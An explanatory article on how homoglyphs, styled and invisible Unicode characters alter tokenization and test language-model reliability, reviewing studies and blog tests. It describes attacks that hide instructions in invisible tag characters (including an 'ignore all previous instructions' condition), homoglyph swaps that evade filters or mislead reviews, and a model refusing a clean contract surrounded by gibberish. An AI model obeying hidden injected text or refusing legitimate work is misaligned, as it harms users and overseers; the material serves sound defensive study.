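# Unusual characters and token density as tests of language-model reliability

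## Characters, bytes and tokens

A language model is a program that predicts what text should come next from the text so far. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Other software first converts the text into a series of numbers, in several steps, and the model works only on those numbers. Two sentences that look identical on a screen can become quite different series, for example because one contains a letter from another alphabet or an invisible character.

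Researchers use such changes to test how dependable a model is. If a change doesn't alter the meaning of a question, the answer should stay the same. If the answer changes, some step between the text on the screen and the answer has failed. These changes also matter to companies that run models, because the filters they often place before or after a model to catch unwanted text may turn a sentence into numbers differently from the model itself.

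The path from screen to model runs through five forms of the text: displayed shape, code point, bytes, tokens and vectors.

### Shapes and code points

A computer stores each character as a number, and a font supplies the shape when the character is displayed. Most software takes these numbers from Unicode, a standard maintained by the non-profit Unicode Consortium. Each number is called a code point and is usually written as "U+" followed by the number in hexadecimal (base 16, with A to F as extra digits). The Latin letter o, for example, is U+006F. *General Structure*, the chapter of the standard that explains its design, gives the full range as 1,114,112 code points. Version 18.0 brought the number of characters to 172,808, according to the Consortium's post *Announcing the Unicode Standard, Version 18.0* (2026).

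Characters in this sense are abstract, and they do not match shapes one to one. The Cyrillic letter for the sound p has one customary italic form in Russia and another in Serbia, but both are U+043F. Conversely, Latin o, Cyrillic o and Greek omicron look the same in most fonts, but each has its own code point. The Unicode Consortium deliberately accepts this ambiguity because the letters belong to three different scripts and many older encodings already distinguished them. Merging letters by shape would also break everyday operations such as converting text to lowercase. Unicode has three capital letters shaped like a D with a bar through it, each with a different lowercase form. If all three shared a code point, a program would have to guess which lowercase form to use.

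A look-alike character, or homoglyph, looks the same or nearly the same as another character but has a different code point. Cyrillic o, U+043E, is a look-alike of Latin o.

A styled character is a decorated form of a letter that has its own code point. Mathematicians use a bold n and a plain n for different quantities, so Unicode has a "mathematical bold small n" at U+1D427, which stays bold even when copied into a plain text file. Full-width letters, which come from East Asian standards, are also styled characters. Ordinary bold letters are not, because the word processor applies the bold as formatting and doesn't change the code point.

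An invisible character is a code point that normally displays nothing itself, though it can affect its neighbours. *Data interference* (Di Cristofaro, 2025) explains that the emoji of a face with spiral eyes is three code points: a face with crossed-out eyes, a "dizzy" symbol, and an invisible zero-width joiner that makes software draw the two as one picture. Persian spelling also needs invisible characters. *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (Unicode Consortium, 2025) includes a string of Persian letters that means "names", but means "a letter" with a zero-width non-joiner inside it. Invisible characters have also been abused. Version 18.0 of Unicode recommends that software make improper uses of one family, the variation selectors, visible in text, and the Consortium's announcement gives attacks on AI applications as a reason.

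### Bytes

Files and networks carry bytes, groups of eight binary digits, so each code point must be encoded as one or more bytes. The usual encoding is UTF-8, which 98.3% of websites used in July 2024, according to a survey that Di Cristofaro cites. Yergeau (2003), in *UTF-8, a transformation format of ISO 10646*, sets the number of bytes by code point range. Code points up to U+007F, which cover the unaccented Latin letters, digits and common punctuation, take one byte. Those up to U+07FF take two, those up to U+FFFF take three, and all higher code points take four.

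In Latin letters, the word "not" has the code points U+006E, U+006F and U+0074. UTF-8 encodes each of these in one byte, so the word is three bytes long (6E 6F 74 in hexadecimal). The Cyrillic letter that looks like o is U+043E, which takes two bytes. Its code point has eleven binary digits, 10000111110. UTF-8 puts the first five after the marker 110 and the other six after the marker 10, which gives 11010000 and 10111110, or D0 BE. If the Cyrillic letter replaces the Latin o, the word becomes 6E D0 BE 74, which is four bytes long but looks the same on screen.

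### Tokens and vectors

A few models take bytes as input, but most use larger pieces of text because bytes make for very long sequences. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into these pieces, which are called tokens. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) describes the vocabulary as a fixed list of strings, each with a whole number as its ID. The model uses the ID to look up a row in a large table. The row is a vector, a list of numbers adjusted during training, and the model computes with vectors from then on.

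The way text is split into tokens therefore determines which vectors the model receives. If the vocabulary contains "dogs", the model gets one vector that covers both the animal and the plural. If it contains only "dog" and "s", the model can reuse what it has learned about "dog", but must combine the two tokens to represent the plural.

Replacing letters with look-alikes can split a word into more tokens. In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) wanted to let authors prove that a model had trained on their work, and one of their methods was to plant look-alike letters in documents before publication. They showed how the tokenizer of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, split the words of "I have a dream" with and without these swaps. Plain "have" is a single token (ID 423). One set of swaps turns it into three tokens (289, 16142, 303), and another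 turns it into four (289, 16142, 85, 16843). "Dream" goes from one token (4320) to four (288, 260, 16142, 76).

Some of these numbers can be decoded. GPT-2's vocabulary begins with the ordinary keyboard characters in their standard order, so the word "I" is 40, v is 85 and m is 76. The number 16142 appears in both altered words where the a should be, so it is almost certainly a single token for the look-alike a. But when the word "a" stood alone with its letter swapped, it became two tokens, 12466 and 108, which is consistent with a split between the letter's two bytes.

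Row 423 of the table contains no reference to rows 289, 16142 or 303. The model can learn that the two spellings are the same word only from its training text, where English words with a stray Cyrillic letter are presumably rare.

An ordinary typing error breaks words up in much the same way, except that a reader can see the error. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) gives the example of "development", which is one token when spelled correctly, three when a letter is missing, and four when a letter is added or two letters are changed.

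### How a tokenizer learns its pieces

The most common method is byte-pair encoding, or BPE. It starts from single symbols and repeatedly joins the most frequent neighbouring pair until the vocabulary reaches the size the designer chose. For example, suppose the training text contains "not" six times, "hot" three times and "note" twice, and the starting vocabulary is the five letters e, h, n, o and t.

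1. Count the neighbouring pairs. The pair o-t occurs 11 times (six in "not", three in "hot", two in "note"), n-o occurs 8 times, h-o 3 times and t-e twice. Join o and t, and add "ot" to the vocabulary.
2. Count again with "ot" as one symbol. Now n-ot occurs 8 times, h-ot 3 times and ot-e twice. Add "not".
3. Count again. The pair h-ot occurs 3 times and not-e twice. Add "hot", and stop.

The vocabulary now has eight entries, and the order of the joins is saved with it. To tokenize new text, the tokenizer splits it into letters and applies the joins in that order. The word "not" goes from n, o, t to n, ot and then to the single token "not". The word "note" ends as two tokens, "not" and "e".

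With a Cyrillic o in "not", every join fails, because the rule that builds "ot" requires a Latin o and the rule that builds "not" requires "ot". The word stays split into n, the Cyrillic o and t, and the vocabulary does not contain the Cyrillic o. Some tokenizers replace such a letter with a single "unknown" token, so the model cannot recover which letter it was. Others use byte fallback, in which the vocabulary includes all 256 possible bytes, so any character can be represented by its bytes. With byte fallback, the toy word becomes four tokens (n, D0, BE and t) instead of one.

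Real vocabularies are far larger. Altıntaş and colleagues compared fourteen, ranging from 259 entries to more than 256,000. The larger ones are built from text in many languages, so a Cyrillic o will often have its own token. But replacing a Latin o with it still prevents the joins that would have formed the whole English word.

Unigram, another common method, starts with a very large set of candidate pieces, assigns each a probability, and removes those whose loss least worsens its fit to the training text. It then splits new text into the most probable sequence of the remaining pieces. A third method, WordPiece, merges symbols as BPE does, but chooses the merge that makes the training text most probable. All three favour strings that were frequent in the tokenizer's training text. Altıntaş and colleagues give the example of the typing error "teh", which is more likely to be a single token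 in a tokenizer trained on unedited web pages than in one trained on edited prose.

Designers also add their own rules. Most tokenizers first split the text at spaces, so "New York" can never be one token, however often it appears. Some also normalize the characters before splitting the text.

### What normalisation repairs

The standard form of this cleaning-up is normalisation, which rewrites text so that characters Unicode defines as equivalent get one standard form. Unicode allows more than one way to write some characters. For example, Ç can be one code point, or a plain C followed by a separate cedilla that combines with it. A search for one should find the other.

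The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) distinguishes two degrees of equivalence. Canonically equivalent sequences represent the same abstract character and should always look and behave alike, as with the two ways of writing Ç. Sequences with the weaker compatibility equivalence also represent the same abstract character but may look or behave differently, as with a superscript 9 and a plain 9.

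Each degree has its own normalisation form. NFC splits every character into its canonical parts, puts accents and other marks in a fixed order, and then recombines the parts into single code points where it can. NFKC does the same but also applies the compatibility mappings when it splits characters. It splits the single-character ligature "fi" into f and i, and turns a superscript 5 into 5 and the mathematical bold n into n. NFC leaves all three unchanged.

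Neither form changes the Cyrillic o. Unicode equivalence depends on which abstract character a code point represents, not on how it looks, and Cyrillic o is a different letter from Latin o. By contrast, the ohm sign, the symbol for electrical resistance, becomes a Greek capital omega under NFC because Unicode treats them as the same character with two code points.

Far more pairs of characters look alike than are formally equivalent. *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (2026), which concerns hidden marks in text, counted the pairs of characters that could stand in for each other and found 36,066 across scripts, compared with 2,645 linked by compatibility. Counting pairs exaggerates the number of characters involved, since ten characters that all resemble one another make 45 pairs, and hardly anybody types many of these characters. Even so, a program that relies on NFKC to undo look-alikes will miss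 most of them.

For resemblance Unicode has a separate resource, the confusables data, which belongs to *Unicode Security Mechanisms*, also known as UTS #39. Its original purpose was to catch impostor names, such as a "paypal" with Cyrillic letters in it. The data file assigns a prototype to each listed character, usually a common letter that it resembles; paultendo, in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, puts the number of listed characters at about 6,565. To compare two strings, a program computes what the standard calls a skeleton for each:

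1. Take accented characters apart into letter and accent.
2. Delete the characters that software normally ignores in display, which include the zero-width ones.
3. Replace each remaining character with its prototype.
4. Take accented characters apart once more.

(Right-to-left text needs an extra reordering step at the start.) If the skeletons match, the strings are confusable. The table shows what each of the three procedures does to four versions of "not".

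| Version of "not" | Code points | UTF-8 bytes | After NFC | After NFKC | Skeleton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin letters only | 3 | 3 | unchanged | unchanged | not |
| Cyrillic o | 3 | 4 | unchanged | unchanged | not |
| Mathematical bold n | 3 | 6 | unchanged | plain "not" | not |
| Zero-width space after the n | 4 | 6 | unchanged | unchanged | not |

The skeleton procedure is meant for comparing strings and is unsuitable as a general treatment for text. The Unicode Consortium states that skeletons are not meant for display. The digit 1 becomes a small letter l because the two look alike, so a sum full of ones would come out as nonsense. The confusables data, which goes by shape, also differs in places from NFKC, which goes by identity. In *Unicode ships one confusable map. You need two*, paultendo points out that the old "long s" becomes f in the confusables data and s under NFKC,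 while a mathematical bold capital I becomes a small l in the confusables data and a plain I under NFKC. NFKC also discards distinctions that sometimes carry meaning, and the Unicode Consortium considers it most suitable for restricted uses such as user names and other identifiers.

### Token density

Look-alikes, styled letters and typing errors all tend to make a text longer in tokens without making it longer to read. Token density puts a number on that:

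token density = number of tokens ÷ number of characters

Its inverse is characters per token. A related measure, which researchers often call fertility, counts by words:

tokens per word = number of tokens ÷ number of words

Token density can be calculated from Wei and colleagues' GPT-2 numbers. "I have a dream" has 4 words and 14 characters, including spaces. In plain letters it is 4 tokens, which gives a density of 4 ÷ 14, or about 0.29, with 3.5 characters per token and 1 token per word. Replacing letters in "have" and "dream" with look-alikes (three letters in total, judging by the token IDs) raises the count to 1 + 4 + 1 + 4 = 10 tokens. The density is then 10 ÷ 14, or about 0.71, with 1.4 characters per token and 2.5 tokens per word.

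Tokens per character can understate the effect of invisible characters, because inserting them raises both the token count and the character count. A text can gain many tokens while its density barely changes, so comparing token counts directly is safer when the visible text is the same. Tokens per word depends on knowing where words end, which is harder in Chinese because it has no spaces between words.

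Some sources count in bytes, so their figures need converting before they can be compared with densities per character. In the training runs of Altıntaş and colleagues, 100 billion tokens covered about 100 gigabytes of text with a byte-level tokenizer (1 byte per token) and about 471 gigabytes with Google's Gemma 2 tokenizer (about 4.7 bytes per token). Some of the text was in Chinese and Farsi, whose characters take two or three bytes each, so the Gemma 2 tokenizer averaged fewer than 4.7 characters per token.

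Ordinary text can also have a high token density, depending on which languages the tokenizer learned from. For the same 12 Ukrainian legal terms, *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026) reports averages ranging from 3.5 tokens per word with the tokenizer for Meta's Maverick to 6.6 with the one for Alibaba's Qwen3. A test that uses look-alike characters changes both the characters and the number of tokens, so a drop in accuracy could come from either.

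### What counts as a failure

A stressor is a change to the input, meant to leave its meaning intact, that is used to test a model. Write f(x) for the model's answer to a text x, and s(x) for the text after the stressor. The reliability requirement is then

f(s(x)) = f(x)

where "equal" means the same in substance, since two wordings of one answer are no cause for complaint.

The requirement that a model's answer stay the same applies only if the meaning is unchanged. It is safe to assume this for a Cyrillic o in "not". But in the Persian non-joiner example the word itself has changed, and a mathematician who writes bold n for one quantity and plain n for another has written two different formulas. A model that changes its answer in those cases may be interpreting the text correctly. Test builders therefore have to check whether the meaning is unchanged for each stressor and each language.

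Three kinds of failure can follow, and it helps to keep them apart because they call for different evidence.

Finding wrong answers, meaning those that disagree with the facts, requires an answer key. Researchers usually report accuracy, the share of questions the model gets right, before and after the change to the text. They often give the relative drop, the accuracy lost divided by the accuracy on the unchanged text.

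An answer is inconsistent if it disagrees with the model's own answer to the unchanged text, so inconsistency can be detected without an answer key. A model can be perfectly consistent and still get every question wrong. Accuracy can also stay nearly the same while many answers change. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and a stressor then turns 8 right answers wrong and 6 wrong answers right. Accuracy falls from 80% to 78%, a relative drop of only 2.5%, but 14 questions have flipped, meaning that their answers changed between right and wrong. A change from one wrong answer to another is also inconsistent, but it affects neither accuracy nor the number of flips.

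The remaining kind of failure occurs in a check, meaning a filter, classifier or detector that judges text before or after a model handles it. Unusual characters can make a check miss text it should catch or block text that is harmless. A check that looks for exact words will not recognise a word whose code points have changed, and one that rejects every mixture of alphabets will also reject a harmless English sentence that gives a Russian company's name in Cyrillic. These errors often arise because two programs interpret the same text differently. Di Cristofaro gives an example from linguistics, where a "token" is roughly a word. In a short sentence containing emoji and look-alike letters, a person counts 8 tokens, one standard program counts 9, and two others count 13. When a check and a model differ in this way, the model's accuracy is no protection, because a model that copes well with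 look-alikes will understand, and may act on, text that the check failed to recognise.

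## What look-alike and styled characters do to a model's answers

Early language software usually did one job, such as translating sentences or labelling comments as abusive, and a few swapped letters could ruin its output. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) reports that performance on several such jobs fell substantially when visually similar characters replaced ordinary ones. In *Bad Characters* (2021), Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues used only changes that a reader would not notice.

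They tested eight models, five open-source and three commercial, on five tasks: translating sentences, detecting abusive comments, judging whether one sentence contradicts another, picking out names, and recognising emotions. Their changes included look-alikes and invisible characters, and also control characters that reorder or delete text on the screen. For each sentence, a search program tried up to a few hundred altered versions and kept the one that did the most harm. One change was often enough to reduce performance significantly, and three broke most of the models. When the researchers tried to force a verdict of their choice on pairs of sentences, they succeeded in up to 80% of cases with five changes. (With no changes they would have "succeeded" in about 33%, since one of the three verdicts they aimed for was the correct one.)

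When tested, Google Translate rendered "paypal" in Russian as "PayPal", but with a Cyrillic a in the word, it returned the Russian for "father". Boucher and colleagues traced such errors to the model's vocabulary. If the vocabulary had a token containing the look-alike, the model received a vector that had rarely come up in training and was probably poor. Otherwise, it received the "unknown" token.

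Byte fallback now at least lets the letter reach the model. Today's general-purpose models have also trained on far more text than those of 2021, odd spellings included, and they usually read whole documents, whereas the inputs that Boucher and colleagues sent to Microsoft's translation service had fewer than 50 characters. But some of the apparent progress may come from easier tests. Most of the newer results below come from fixed sets of swaps, which miss weaknesses that a program searching for the most harmful swap will find.

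### How a model recovers a broken word

A language model passes its vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, a step called attention brings information from other positions into each vector, and a second step then transforms each vector separately. The early layers do much to join the pieces of a split word. *From Tokens to Words* reports that the vector for the last piece takes in a lot of information from the earlier pieces in the first two layers and almost none afterwards. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) gives a similar summary of earlier research, in which attention gathers the pieces and the second step retrieves a representation of the whole word.

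In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models need to recover the original word. They gave three models multiple-choice questions split into single characters, then compared the vectors in each layer with the model's vectors for whole tokens. In Google's Gemma-2-9B, about 96% of the original tokens were among the five closest matches at some position in the text, and accuracy fell by only 4 to 8 percentage points.

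The researchers then removed the recovered words from the vectors. Accuracy dropped sharply if the removal began in the early layers but hardly at all if it began in the late ones, presumably because the model had already used the words by then. Blocking attention between characters of the same word in the early layers also reduced both word recovery and accuracy. So the models rebuilt words and worked with those rather than simply reasoning letter by letter.

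The size of the effect depends on the model. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B lost 2 to 9 points on the same questions, while Meta's smaller Llama-3.2-3B lost 31 to 36. Yang and colleagues could not trace the differences between model families to any single design feature.

In that experiment the letters were all correct. A look-alike sets the model a second problem, because it must also work out which letter the strange character stands for. It has two sources of evidence, the pieces of the word and the surrounding text, and probability theory gives a rule for combining them:

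P(word | pieces, context) ∝ P(pieces | word) × P(word | context)

The left side is the probability of a word given everything on the page, and ∝ means "is proportional to". On the right, the first factor measures how well the pieces fit the word, and the second measures how likely the word is in that context. No model is known to carry out this exact calculation, but the rule is a useful guide to when recovery should work. With one odd letter in "liability", the other eight letters leave no serious alternative. If the model doesn't recognise a digit, the pieces give no information about which digit it is, so the model has only the context to go on.

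Tests with visible errors fit this pattern. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes a small test of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, with 100 questions per setting. With mild letter substitutions in English, the model answered about one fewer question in a hundred correctly. Swapping neighbouring letters reduced its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 0.92 to about 0.79. In Chinese, replacing some characters with others that had nearby code points reduced accuracy on a similar test from 0.94 to 0.64. A Chinese character is often a whole word or half of one, so replacing it removes more information than changing a letter does in English.

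### A test with contracts and medical instructions

The most direct test of look-alikes on recent models is *The new DDoS*, a February 2026 blog post by paultendo. He wanted to know whether somebody could alter a contract so that it looked normal to a person but an AI reviewer overlooked or misread a clause. He wrote a software licence, a consulting contract with harsh terms, and discharge instructions for a heart attack patient. He tested them on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and a faster version of it, and on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. He made over 130 calls to the models with randomness at its lowest setting, and repeated most variants five times and some three times.

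For the contracts, each model had to summarise every clause, list the ones that created financial risk, and name the specific terms that did so, so a model that couldn't read an altered term would leave a visible gap. The first swaps altered legal words such as "indemnify". Later swaps altered words whose loss would reverse a clause's meaning, especially "not". In the consulting contract, the consultant's liability "shall not be limited to the total fees paid", so a reviewer who missed "not" would wrongly report a cap. The heart patient's instructions contained "not" 28 times, and each one mattered for safety.

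| Change to the document | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None (contract) | 23 of 23 clauses covered | 23 of 23 |
| 12 letters swapped | 23 of 23 | 23 of 23 |
| 16 key words altered in the consulting contract | all 70 readings correct | all 70 correct |
| 57% of lowercase letters replaced in the consulting contract | liability clause correct in 3 of 3 runs | 3 of 3 |
| Every "not" altered in the medical text | 28 of 28 in each run | 28 of 28 |
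| 54% of lowercase letters replaced in the medical text | 28 of 28 in each run | 28 of 28 |
| Gibberish added before and after the contract | 23 of 23 | refused every time |

Neither of the two stronger models misread a clause, although the most heavily altered contract took up about five times as many tokens. Haiku was poorly suited to the test because it covered only 10 of the 23 clauses in the unaltered contract. Its score fell to 6.8 when gibberish surrounded the clean contract but rose to 13.2 when the surrounded contract also had swapped letters. This looks more like noise than an effect of the characters.

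paultendo attributes the success to context, and argues that a sentence like the one about liability has only one coherent reading. That can't be the whole explanation. With the word missing, "shall be limited to the total fees paid" is perfectly good English and a very common term in contracts. The rest of the consulting contract was hostile to the consultant, which might have tipped the balance towards unlimited liability. But the models probably recognised many of the characters too. When he asked GPT-5.2 directly whether anyone had manipulated the text, it listed the substitutions one by one.

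His choice of characters may have made that easier. He picked 14 substitutes that resemble ordinary letters in one font, Geneva, and 11 of them are Latin letters with an added hook, stroke or similar feature. A reader would notice them in many other fonts. It is also fairly easy to learn which plain letter each one stands for, because people already use such letters as decoration online. 12 of the 26 lowercase letters had no substitute, so even the text with 57% of its letters replaced kept the rest, along with its capitals, digits and punctuation.

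The sample is also small. The five runs on each word used almost no randomness, so they mostly repeat the same result and are closer to one observation than to five. Counted that way, each model read 42 different critical words correctly, 14 in the contract and 28 in the medical text. By a common rule of thumb, if n independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. For 42 words that is about 7%, which would be an alarming rate of misreading "not" in a hospital. The rule also assumes independent trials, and words from just two documents are hardly independent.

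On one of the finer measures, Sonnet named an average of 26.2 of the contract's 30 specific risk terms in the clean version, 22.0 with three letters swapped, and 28.0 with twelve swapped. Swapping more letters should not improve the answers, so these differences are probably due to chance, but with that much variation a modest loss of detail would be easy to miss.

The post has not been peer reviewed, and its author recommends his own software library as a defence against the characters he describes. But he published his code and raw results, and his finding that strong models understand text despite the swaps gives readers little reason to use the library. That finding deserves more trust than his warnings about other software, which he argued for but didn't measure.

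Sonnet's refusals are a different kind of failure. The contract inside the gibberish was clean, and GPT-5.2 reviewed it without trouble, so anyone able to add hidden text to a document could have stopped Sonnet from reading it. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026), which applied 13 structural changes to the text of problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, similarly notes that safety training can cause a model to mistake an odd-looking problem for an attack. Leading commercial models otherwise held up far better than the freely downloadable ones, two of which, Nemotron-7B and Qwen3-30B, had average accuracy drops of 53% and 47%.

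### Where context gives the wrong answer

A model uses context to recover what a text probably says, so it will misread a text that says something improbable. In *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems*, Alexander, Juneja and colleagues (2026) used this tendency to write homework that chatbots would answer wrongly.

The researchers first tried swapping characters in textbook questions, but this didn't stop ChatGPT and Gemini from solving a problem about irrational numbers, even when nearly every character was altered and a person would have struggled to read it. That agrees with paultendo's result, but another trial, which used no unusual characters, shows that the models may have relied little on reading the question. The original question asks whether the product of a nonzero rational number and an irrational number is always irrational,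 which it is. The researchers deleted the word "rational", which makes the claim false, since √2 is a nonzero number and √2 × √2 = 2. The models put the missing word back and declared the statement true.

The researchers therefore began rewording questions where necessary so that each differed from the textbook in a small detail, often a number. They then replaced that detail with a look-alike. In one question, they replaced the textbook's 8-gallon jug with one whose size was written as a look-alike of 6, but Gemini solved the problem for 8 gallons.

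The rule from earlier shows why. Suppose, with invented numbers, that familiarity with the textbook makes 8 ninety-nine times as likely as 6, and that there are no neighbouring letters to help. If the model has learned nothing about the strange character, the odds stay at 99 to 1 and it answers as if the character stood for 8. If it has learned that the character is 1,000 times as likely to stand for 6 as for 8, the odds become 1,000 to 99 in favour of 6, a probability of about 91%.

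Replacing more characters sometimes made the problem easier. The researchers took a textbook series that begins 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and replaced every 1 with a character that looks like 7. ChatGPT misread the character as π, but because it appeared in every term, the model could factor it out and use the right method. When the researchers replaced only the first 1, ChatGPT wrote that some symbols hadn't displayed properly, assumed the unusual one was a 1, and solved the original series, which gave the wrong answer.

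Alexander and colleagues report that they could eventually make ChatGPT and Gemini fail on all 69 of their text-only questions, with about three altered characters and fewer than two attempts on average. This doesn't show how often look-alikes cause mistakes, because the researchers used only characters that the models failed to recognise when asked, and kept trying until they had a failure, up to 12 times for one question. They also don't report accuracy on the reworded questions in ordinary characters. At least one failure seems to have come from rewording alone, since the smallest number of altered characters was zero. Some of the errors are also minor. In one, ChatGPT read "7x" as "x" in a question about irrational numbers, but the statement is true either way and the proof is almost the same.

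The paper doesn't name the versions of ChatGPT and Gemini either, so nobody can match its results to a particular model. It does show that a single unrecognised symbol can change which problem a current chatbot solves. This result is compatible with paultendo's, because he chose characters for their resemblance to letters, while Alexander and colleagues chose theirs for being unrecognisable.

Names are harder to recover than ordinary words. The rest of a headline about strong earnings could fit hundreds of companies, so the model must identify the company from the name itself. In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) built a simulated trading system that matched headlines to stocks and judged whether the news was good. When they put look-alike characters in the company names, FinBERT, a small language model specialised in finance, failed on about 99% of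 the headlines.

In the companion post *Your LLM reads Unicode codepoints, not glyphs. That's an attack surface*, paultendo attributes the contrast with his own results to the task, since matching a name depends on its exact tokens, whereas a clause can be understood from its surroundings. That is plausible, but FinBERT is also a much older and smaller kind of model than GPT-5.2, and no one has compared the two on the same names. Rizvani and colleagues report that their attacks, which included hidden sentences as well as look-alikes, carried over to nine other models, including OpenAI's o3. Altering headlines on a single day in a 14-month simulation reduced the system's profits by about 3% on average and, in the worst case, lowered its annual return by 17.7 percentage points.

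A model may have no context to help it read account numbers, product codes and variable names, and it isn't always clear that it should recover the plain version. Most programming languages treat a variable name containing a Cyrillic o as different from the all-Latin name. If a programmer asks why the code fails and the model reads the two names as the same, it will miss the bug.

Styled characters raise the same difficulty in formulas. The styling rarely matters in ordinary prose, but it can still make a model less accurate if the text isn't normalised first. Altıntaş and colleagues found a large drop in accuracy on styled text in the models they trained.

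### Silent correction

In five reviews of the consulting contract with altered key words, GPT-5.2 never mentioned that anything was unusual, while Sonnet pointed it out in four out of five. GPT-5.2 still gave the right answers, so it met the requirement that f(s(x)) = f(x) and would get a perfect score on a test that only compares answers.

But the contract still contains the strange characters. Suppose a lawyer reads the model's accurate summary, which mentions a duty to indemnify, and then searches the contract for "indemnify" to check the wording. A simple search, which compares code points, finds nothing, so she might conclude that the model invented the clause. A colleague who only runs the search would conclude that the contract has no such duty.

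In 2021, a Google search for "The meaning of life" returned about 990 million results, but when Boucher and colleagues added 250 invisible characters to the phrase, it returned none. They reported the problem to Google and pointed out that a dishonest firm could use such characters to hide bad news in its financial filings from the search engines that analysts use. An analyst who relied on a language model might still get the news, but a database built from the same filings could lack it, and neither the model nor the database would show that the filing contained unusual characters.

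paultendo lists other software at risk, including screen readers, medical record systems and the tools that lawyers use to sort evidence. Sonnet raised the first of these itself in its reply on the medical text, with the example of a blind patient whose screen reader fails to pronounce "not" properly. He didn't test any of these programs, and they may differ, since some clean up text on arrival. Copying is a simpler risk. If somebody pastes a clause from the reviewed contract into a new one, the altered letters go with it.

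A follow-up question to the model can reveal the substitutions. When paultendo asked whether a document contained non-standard characters or signs of manipulation, both GPT-5.2 and Sonnet found them every time. So the models could detect the substitutions, and they failed to mention them during a review because of the task they were given. He gives no false-alarm rate, though, and a question that suggests tampering might lead a model to report it in a harmless document that quotes Russian or uses mathematical symbols.

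The alternative is to repair the text before any program reads it, so that the model, the search engine and the screen reader all receive the same letters. paultendo reports that his library restored every altered term in his tests, but this was close to certain because its table of look-alikes draws on the same project that supplied the characters. Boucher and colleagues did without a table by turning the text into an image and having a program read the letters back. This undid most of the look-alikes but lowered the quality of translations of ordinary text by 6.2%, because the program sometimes misread unaltered letters.

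## What invisible characters do to a model's answers

Invisible characters can affect a model in two ways. One placed inside a word can stop the tokenizer from joining the letters on either side, so the model receives unfamiliar tokens, much as it does when a look-alike replaces a letter. A run of invisible characters can also encode a message that the model reads but a person does not see, which adds text to the input rather than garbling the text already there.

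### Legitimate uses

Many invisible characters are necessary to the text that contains them. The Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters* describes layout controls, which display nothing but influence where lines and words break, which shape a letter takes, and how software orders text that mixes two directions. One of these is the Persian non-joiner, which can turn one word into another. In Indic scripts, such as the Devanagari used for Hindi, joiners and non-joiners control how neighbouring consonants combine. A writer who quotes Hebrew in an English sentence may need a direction mark to keep the punctuation on the correct side of the quotation.

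Some emoji also use invisible characters. Most national flags are pairs of special letters, but AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* explains that the flags of England, Scotland and Wales are each a black flag followed by invisible "tag characters" that spell a code for the region. If a program deletes the tag characters to protect a model, the flag of England may become a plain black flag.

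Some invisible characters get into text by accident. Software sometimes puts a zero-width no-break space at the start of a file to mark it as Unicode. read262's *Unicode Format-Control Characters* notes that this character can end up in the middle of a text when someone joins two files.

Whether a character is invisible also depends on the software that displays it. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested how 235 control and format characters displayed in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file. It found 130 that had no visible effect in any of the three, but warned that some of those might still show up in other programs. *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters*, a 2024 post on the linguistics blog Language Log, links to a file with the blog's name in tag characters between two square brackets. Some readers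 saw only the brackets, while others saw a row of accented letters and symbols, apparently because their browsers had detected the wrong encoding.

### Broken words

Suppose a zero-width space follows the n in "not". Altıntaş and colleagues found three treatments of zero-width characters among the tokenizers they compared. Some keep the character as its three bytes, some have a token for it, and some remove it or replace it with a standard equivalent. With the small vocabulary from the byte-pair example earlier, the results would be:

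- three bytes: n, E2, 80, 8B, ot (five tokens)
- its own token: n, the zero-width space, ot (three tokens)
- removed: not (one token)

The same character can therefore disrupt one model's input and leave another's untouched. According to *Fall of Giants* (2021), some older systems turned an unrecognised character into an "unknown" token, which added noise, while others dropped it, which made it harmless.

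Words with invisible characters between their letters should be easier for a model to repair than words with look-alike characters, because every letter is still correct. The single-character test by Yang and colleagues suggests that strong models would handle them, but it put no foreign tokens between the letters. Senders of phishing mail also insert invisible characters to evade filters that search for exact words.

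Removing invisible characters protects English text, but a tokenizer that removes the Persian non-joiner gives the model identical tokens for two words that differ only in that character. The model can then distinguish them only by context.

*Out of Sight* (2026) proposes inserting invisible characters into text to protect it from AI crawlers, programs that collect and process web pages. Its method searches for insertions that make a model less certain of what comes next and cause it to assign less probability to ordinary language, while the page looks the same to a human visitor.

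### Hidden messages

The tag characters can carry a message because they mirror the ordinary keyboard characters. In January 2024, Riley Goodside, who experiments with prompts for language models, showed that ChatGPT would follow invisible instructions in pasted text. In his example, it created an image requested only in the invisible text. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, suggested that tokenizers could handle such characters because training data had contained them.

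The most systematic test is *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026). It reverses the usual CAPTCHA by using text that machines can read and people can't. Graves wrote 30 trivia questions and hid an instruction in each to give a wrong answer. If the model gave only that wrong answer, it had followed the hidden instruction.

Graves hid the instructions in two ways, one with tag characters and the other with a code made of zero-width characters. The zero-width code is much longer: a 12-character instruction took 96 invisible characters, compared with 12 in tags. For each method he used four conditions:

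1. The model received no hint that the question contained hidden text.
2. The system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, mentioned the invisible characters and said that they encoded an instruction.
3. The system prompt also explained how to decode them.
4. The system prompt explained the decoding, and the hidden text told the model to ignore all previous instructions.

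That makes eight conditions with hidden text, plus a control without any, or 9 × 30 = 270 cases. Graves ran them on five models, with and without a tool that let the model write and run Python code, and repeated each condition at least three times. Three repetitions would give 270 × 5 × 2 × 3 = 8,100 answers, and extra runs brought the total to 8,308.

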